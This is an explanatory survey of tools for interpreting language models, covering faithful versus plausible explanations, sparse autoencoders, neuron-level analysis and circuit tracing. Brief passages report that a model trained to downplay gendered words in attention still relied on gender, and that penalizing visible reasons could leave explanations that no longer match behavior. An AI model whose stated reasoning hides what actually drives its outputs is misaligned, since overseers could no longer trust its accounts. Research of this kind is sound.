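# The limits of tools for interpreting and explaining language models

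## What would count as a faithful explanation of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but they do not write the rules by which the finished network answers a question, and nobody can simply read those rules off its billions of numerical parameters. Interpretability, or explainability (many researchers use the words interchangeably), is the study of why a model gave a particular output.

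*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 problems that stand in the way of making these models safe. One of them, covered in Section 3.4, is that "Tools for Interpreting or Explaining LLM Behavior Are Absent or Lack Faithfulness". The section ends with 17 research questions, numbered 98 to 114. The paper came out in April 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

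One argument for interpretability tools is that the alternative, testing what a model does, has serious weaknesses. Scores depend on the test conditions: GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% when researchers changed the prompting and gave it a code interpreter. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. On programming-contest problems that predated its training cutoff, GPT-4 did better on more popular problems, but there was no such link for later problems, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers. Developers also train away the failures they know about in simple settings, but similar failures can remain elsewhere. ChatGPT showed little stereotyping in plain tests but a good deal when users asked it to play a persona. Behavioral tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a correct explanation would also provide some information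 about how the model handles other inputs.

### From text to activations to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", it should assign most of the probability to "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for an answer of a few paragraphs.

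Anwar and colleagues sorted explanation tools into two families by the part of this process they are used to study. One family is for examining the model's internals. Researchers use it to look for features, which are properties of the text or task that the model represents in its activations, and they often assume that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property from activations alone. The family also includes sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, and the search for circuits, the subsets of a network said to carry out particular tasks.

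The other family of methods gets the model to put its reasoning into a form people can read. This is usually a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, or a self-explanation it gives when asked. The model can also write a computer program that solves the problem when run. The program is a complete account of how it reaches its answer, but this approach works only for tasks that can be specified formally. Prose explanations aren't limited to such tasks, but a model generates them one token at a time, like everything else it writes, and nothing in that process forces the stated reasons to match the model's computation.

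### Faithful is different from convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a central distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers asked people how they would decide and presented the answer as the model's reasoning, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

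The worst explanations are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasoning. Studying the explanation more closely will not help the judge, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

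An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights never showed what the model had relied on. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

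Lyu and colleagues also warn that a model may not use all the information it contains, which matters most for tools that read a model's internals. Experimenters have found grammatical properties such as tense in the activations of models whose task did not depend on tense. A probe that finds a property therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

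Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's output and compare it with an explanation, so researchers test the predictions that follow from the explanation. They change the model's input, or the model itself, and check whether the result matches the prediction. This is called counterfactual simulatability, and Anwar and colleagues favored it because it suits almost any model and any kind of explanation.

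Suppose a language model rejects 100 loan applications and, when asked why, writes that the reason was the applicants' incomes. An auditor reruns all 100 applications with only the income raised, and 4 decisions flip. She then restores the incomes and changes only the postcode, and 61 flip. Before the reruns, three people predict all 200 outcomes. The first believes the model's explanation and takes it to mean that income alone decided. The second has no explanation and guesses that every rejection will stand. The third believes that postcode alone decided.

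| Basis for the prediction | Right on 100 income changes | Right on 100 postcode changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of income" | 4 | 39 | 43 of 200 |
| No explanation, guess no change | 96 | 39 | 135 of 200 |
| "Because of postcode" | 96 | 61 | 157 of 200 |

The person who trusted the model does far worse than the person who was told nothing. This comparison is the important one, and recent studies include it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor forecast the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful if it makes such predictions more accurate.

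Even the postcode explanation misses 43 of the 200 outcomes. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that somebody would always find an input on which an explanation fails, because any explanation simplifies. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function returned a random number and had parameters named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. This drop is what the explanation that the original names misled the model would predict.

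*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for explanations in prose. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the model gives the answer its explanation implies, leaving out questions on which the explanation implies nothing. Generality is one minus the average similarity of those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions. In the paper's example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to agree that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no. Precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gets 50%, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to give explanations that people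 like may therefore not improve precision.

The test shows what an output depends on, but two systems can depend on the same things while working differently inside. Lyu and colleagues give the example of different sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list. For tools that read internals, Anwar and colleagues therefore wanted predictions about changes to the internals as well. The test can also reward an explanation that reveals the answer without explaining it. And if the predictors are human, a faithful explanation that they don't understand will score badly.

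The choice of changes also matters, because deleting words can leave gibberish, and a model may react to the gibberish rather than to the loss of the words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by formally defining an attribution's faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance for error, and by requiring that the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions create.

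### Four difficulties for every method

Anwar and colleagues thought that both families of tools run into the same four difficulties.

Every method makes the problem tractable by assuming something about how models work, and it still returns an answer if that assumption is wrong. Much early research on internals assumed that single neurons specialize, but later work found neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. Probing assumes that a classifier has found something the model represents, but the classifier may have picked up a quirk of its training examples. Circuit research assumes that separable circuits exist, and reading a chain of thought assumes that English can express the computation.

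Training does not require a network to use concepts that humans share. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept only directions that they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

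Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, they solved 24 of 51 new ones built on the same concepts. The researchers called this a proof of concept because there were only four players and the exercise may have merely primed them to look for strange moves. The players learned from examples alone. The method doesn't describe the concepts in words, and the researchers doubted that their own descriptions fully captured the ideas.

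The mismatch is partial. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a different chess model, a transformer, which is the type of network behind language models. It detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. Chess is a narrow domain, and a model trained on human writing may well stay closer to human ideas. Where it does not, a researcher who searches only for familiar concepts will miss the others, and a written explanation will replace them with the nearest human equivalent.

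The history of feature-attribution methods supports Anwar and colleagues' concern about evaluations that make a method look better than it is. These methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes across many combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to the feature along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one. Both had appealing mathematical foundations and persuasive case studies, and researchers adopted them for cancer diagnosis, intensive-care alerts and clinical trial design.

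Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, then proved that such scores can be useless for predicting what a model will do. The problem comes from completeness, a property previously considered desirable, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the reference inputs. In a model with a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. If the output is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the feature's score is 0.2, whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

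The theorem extends this to models with many features, for every method that is both complete and linear (when features do not interact, each gets the score it would get on its own). For any two kinds of local behavior that a user wants to tell apart, a moderately flexible network can show either one and get the same score, so no test that uses only the score can guarantee better results than random guessing. For example, a loan applicant's postcode could score zero and still determine whether the loan is approved.

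A worst-case proof doesn't show whether ordinary networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in nearly every test. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about today's systems. They do show that a method can be popular for a long time before anyone checks it against a model's behavior. The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues could guarantee was to repeatedly change the input and run the model, as an auditor would, which took roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels.

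According to Anwar and colleagues, the pattern continued beyond attribution. Researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of another language model, and a stricter evaluation found high error rates in the labels.

Once developers see an undesirable reason in an explanation, they will want to train it away, and the explanation may then stop matching the model's behavior. If the bank penalized its model for every mention of postcodes, the mentions would disappear, but the 61 flipped decisions might remain. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each token and which many researchers had read as explanations. The experimenters trained a model to put minimal weight on words such as "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. In 2024 it was unclear how far the same would happen to newer tools, including chains of thought.

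### The verdict of 2024

Anwar and colleagues concluded that no good method existed for efficiently obtaining explanations that are faithful and account for at least 95% of the variance in a model's behavior on non-trivial tasks. Suppose the loan model gives each application a score. An explanation reaches 95% if the squared errors of its predicted scores add up to at most 5% of the sum of the squared deviations of the real scores from their mean. In research on models' internals, they knew of successes at that level only on toy problems such as modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders.

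The claim sets a high standard and does not define what counts as trivial. The reliability of faithfulness metrics is also still in question, and part of Sun's 2026 thesis examines it for existing chain-of-thought metrics. Still, a single method that met the standard, with reasonable resources, on a task that people actually give to language models would refute the claim.

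## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

Neurons are the obvious place to look for a model's features. After the attention step, each layer runs every token's activation through thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes how strongly it fires and adds its own fixed direction to the activation in proportion. If every neuron fired for one recognizable thing, researchers could label them all and use the labels to interpret the model.

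By 2023 much of the field had given up on interpreting models one neuron at a time. Anthropic (2023) pointed to a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. No short label covers all four, so an auditor who sees this neuron fire learns little.

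### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In symbols, an activation x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction of one feature and each a is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions, but for any one token nearly all the a's are zero. The formula also contains an assumption about linearity: features combine by addition, and a stronger feature is just a longer step in the same direction.

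Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values recovers the right answer. If two features are present at that strength, each measures only 0.5. If all three are, they cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at a time. A neuron in such a model would respond to every feature whose direction overlaps with it, even if those features are unrelated.

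### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately on the model's activations to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code, z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), where the matrix Wₑ and the list bₑ hold learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The code has one value for each entry in a large dictionary of directions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, a typical dictionary has 73,728 entries. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its value in z and adds the results to give the rebuilt activation x̂.

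Training minimizes E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁], where E is the average over the training data. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the values in z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training penalizes use of the dictionary. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild every activation from thousands of entries at once. Several newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps only the k largest values for each token, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more entries than others.

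This loss does not depend on what an activation means or how the model uses it afterwards. Researchers hope that the sparsest description of an activation will also be the one in terms of the model's own features, but the two can differ. Suppose a model has a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a poodle. Using two entries gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The SAE will tend to learn the combined entry, and its "dog" entry will not activate on poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who had seen the "dog" entry activate on terriers and spaniels would have no reason to suspect that it misses poodles.

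The entries come without names, so researchers label them from the passages on which they fire most strongly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took 200 random entries and collected up to 15 of these passages for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each entry from its passages. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description and 100 new passages, predicted which half activated the entry. It was right 90% of the time for a trained SAE, compared with 50% by chance. A score like this shows that the label predicts when the entry fires, but, as with probes, it doesn't show whether the output of the model being studied depends on the entry.

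The early results were nonetheless encouraging. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer language model, a human rater scored neurons and SAE features out of 14 for how well they could interpret them. The median neuron got 0 and the median SAE feature got 12. Within eight months, Anthropic (2024) had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

### A test with a known answer

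Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave every SAE a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, advantages nobody has with a real model. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary entry was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles).

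When all features were equally frequent, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the task was possible. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a fairly good sign.

Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies uneven, as they are in real text, with the most common features present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them from the frequent end. The variance figure can hide this because, with these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common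 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer features with little effect on the variance it explains. This might be a serious problem for an auditor, because a behavior that matters for safety may well be rare.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so it is hard to know how much of the result carries over to real models. TopK's advantage did not carry over, as it performed about the same as the other designs on a real model's activations.

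### Random dictionaries score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs perform on real activations when some of their parts are held at or near random values. They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's activations for 500 million tokens of web text. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and never changed. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, which largely determined in advance which texts would activate each entry.

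They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the field's usual tests. Sparse probing picks the single entry in the code that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that entry classifies new texts. In causal editing, the experimenters replace some values in the code for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue from the edited activation. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

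SAEs with frozen parts scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured with the labeling procedure above, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. The other results for the BatchTopK design are below.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
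| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, come from different table rows, and no frozen version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

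The version that did best was also less random than it sounds, because its directions could still change substantially during training. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to it, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.3, but the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

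These tests are weak because, with 73,728 directions to choose from, some will line up with almost any property by chance. A high probing score may reflect little more than the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs found features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. One possible reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves.

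Even if a trained SAE and a partly random one both pass a test, the trained one may still contain real features that the other lacks. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and propose that new designs should have to clearly outperform the frozen versions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reached a similar view of the tests by auditing SAEBench, the standard suite. Two of the suite's measures switch off selected entries and record the effect on separate classifiers. With 500 entries switched off, scores on both measures got worse as training went on, so taken at face value they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual 5.

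Even that version was often unable to distinguish variants of one design, the comparison researchers make most often. Chanin trained four such variants from three random starting points each, and only 7 of 34 measures separated them with confidence. On several of the others, the best-scoring variant was different for each starting point. Scores on the ordinary one-entry probing test also varied when it was repeated on the same SAE, enough that a difference below 0.035 between two single runs means little. The 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen SAEs is about that size, although they averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise. Noise doesn't explain the editing result, since that score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test.

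### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random numbers from which training starts. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) repeatedly trained TopK SAEs on the same small language model, Pythia-160M, with 40 active entries per token. After matching the dictionaries of two runs as closely as possible, they found that the runs shared about 23 of the 40 active entries, an overlap of 0.40 (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). They also proved that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well from different entries, so differences between dictionaries are only part of the problem.

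Changes to training can make SAE codes more consistent between runs. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative values in the code, so that one entry could represent both a direction and its opposite, the overlap rose to 0.63, or about 31 entries in 40. Adding a penalty that pushes entries used together towards right angles lowered it to 0.53 on Pythia, though the same penalty improved stability on an image model. A more powerful encoder gave nearly identical codes in every run on artificial data but did slightly worse than the standard design on Pythia, with an overlap of 0.38. The more stable SAEs were no better at sparse probing.

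The choice of training text also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that training on chatbot conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications. This fits the artificial test, in which SAEs missed whatever was rare in their training data.

Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has one true mechanism and two SAEs give different candidates for it, they cannot both be right. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest how they could be. They found that Llama-3.1-8B represents many concepts, such as days of the week, years, temperatures and colors, along curved surfaces. The model appears to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output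 probabilities also changed smoothly.

A dictionary of straight directions can only cover a curved surface in patches. In most of the SAEs, some entries fired on calendar years with a particular final digit, and others tracked the decade. There are many equally good ways to divide a surface, so two training runs may well produce different patches. This would also explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones, because more entries allow smaller patches. It also suggests why changing a single entry often steers a model badly, since the change pushes the activation off the surface.

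This is a plausible explanation of the instability, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test how much of it comes from curvature. Under this explanation, SAEs can still capture a concept, but they are harder to interpret. If a concept is spread over a group of entries, a label for any one of them can mislead, and somebody has to find the group. Their method looks for entries that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. It recovered the surfaces for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. They still regard such grouping after the fact as an unreliable workaround.

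Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the linearity assumption more directly. He trained a single direction that steers a language model towards any of four tasks, depending only on how much of it he adds. He also trained two directions that each steer towards a different task, but adding both steers the model towards an unrelated third task. Under the linear hypothesis, adding more of a direction should strengthen the same feature, and adding two directions should produce both features. Hewitt found these directions by optimization, and a model might never produce them by itself. He replies to this objection that nobody has a defensible definition of a "natural" direction, and that optimized directions steer better than the alternatives. His experiments show that models can respond to directions in very non-linear ways, but not how often models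 store their own features like that. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

### Back to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers re-examined the premise that had made SAEs seem necessary, which was that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons were mostly readable all along. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand another 2–4%.

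Cammarata helped first describe superposition in InceptionV1, but now thinks the researchers misread the model. Almost no neuron in its last layer made sense because the layer had ordinary design problems. With later architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. A smaller version has coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, whereas superposition predicts neurons that combine unrelated concepts. In language models, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one function and then extended it. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

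The 90% figure depends on how weakly a neuron can fire and still be counted, and on what one regards as a single job. Cammarata asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero at each step, the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have several. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

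That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measured 23 models. When the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The share falls with size, but the number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Explaining one token of a large model's output may therefore involve a very long list of neurons, even if each has a clear label.

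In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). Judged only by its inputs, it would look like another cat-and-car neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since it allows for neurons that do different things in different contexts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which confirms part of the old worry about them, although the neurons involved mostly represent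 related concepts.

These findings weaken the case for SAEs but don't refute it. An SAE is a second model that only approximates the first, and the trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison left about 15% of the variance unexplained. That error was acceptable when neurons seemed unreadable. It is harder to justify if neurons can be read directly, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But SAEs are mostly trained on activations that sum the contributions of many neurons and of attention. A model has far more neurons than these activations have dimensions, so the neurons' directions must overlap in them even if each neuron has one clear function.

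Researchers are only beginning to make practical comparisons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

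## Can circuits or readings of activations explain why a model acts?

A model can represent something without acting on it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations and picked out fifteen entries that each fire strongly for one name. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still got 98% of the test prompts right with all fifteen removed at once. The entries that distinguished names most sharply tended to have the least effect on the output.

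The model mostly doesn't use these entries to choose its answer, although their labels suggest that it does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, labels like these can mislead because features describe activations in isolation, while many behaviors come from components that interact across layers. Circuit research tries to find those components.

### Finding and testing a circuit

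The basic technique is patching, in which an experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the names, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's answer moves towards the first run's. Munigety did this for each of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step in each layer. Copying the output of a single head in layer 9 was enough to move the answer all the way to the first run's, and earlier research had identified the same head.

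Testing components one by one takes fairly little compute, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best circuit. A model with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, not counting neurons. Worries about circuits in 2024 included the size of this search and the existence of backup components. If a second head takes over when the first is removed, removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

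Once somebody proposes a circuit, there are two standard tests, which Arora and colleagues define as follows. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The experimenters replace every component outside the circuit with its average value over a dataset and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all components have their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1. For the other test, completeness, they average out the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model running and apply the same formula. A perfect circuit then scores 0.

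Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents" by 5 points, and by 0 when all its activations are replaced with their averages. A circuit that preserves 4.5 of those points has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model without the circuit still prefers "are" by 2 points, completeness is 0.4, so something outside the circuit, perhaps a backup, can produce part of the preference. Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than in the rest of the debate, since it only concerns whether the circuit reproduces the behavior on a chosen set of inputs.

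Arora and colleagues ran these tests on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that require a singular or plural verb. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, without an SAE. They found the neurons with a method that estimates every neuron's contribution in a single backward pass through the model, where the usual method needed ten. Finding a good circuit therefore takes much less computation, but the method doesn't rule out other circuits that would do as well. The links between neurons are harder to summarize, since keeping about 100,000 of them preserved just over 80% of the behavior.

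### Attribution graphs

Researchers chose the subject–verb agreement task in advance, and it has a right and a wrong answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produced a single output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail.

They start by building a more readable stand-in for the model, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the neurons in each layer contribute, rather than rebuild a single activation. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons entirely, and the stand-in's top choice for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only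 tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

A stand-in whose output differs from the model's half the time can't explain much, so researchers correct it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because it is built to do so, and the error terms are unexplained.

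The researchers then draw the links. With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activity multiplied by a weight, and the incoming links add up to the receiving feature's total input. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers discard those that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. They then group similar features by hand.

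Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it added "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

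The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the Texas features played a part in the original answer.

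Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method often fails because it does not explain the model's attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. For a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly everything in the graph on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones that matter for safety.

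The intervention checks are also coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and look at the direction of the effect. In a more systematic test, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using its own neurons instead of a stand-in. They traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that the Anthropic team had found. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Two teams found the same steps with different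 tools in different models, which is good evidence that the steps are real, at least for this sort of question. But Arora and colleagues still had to choose the 23 neurons by hand, and they say that reasonably comprehensive circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One behavior, many circuits

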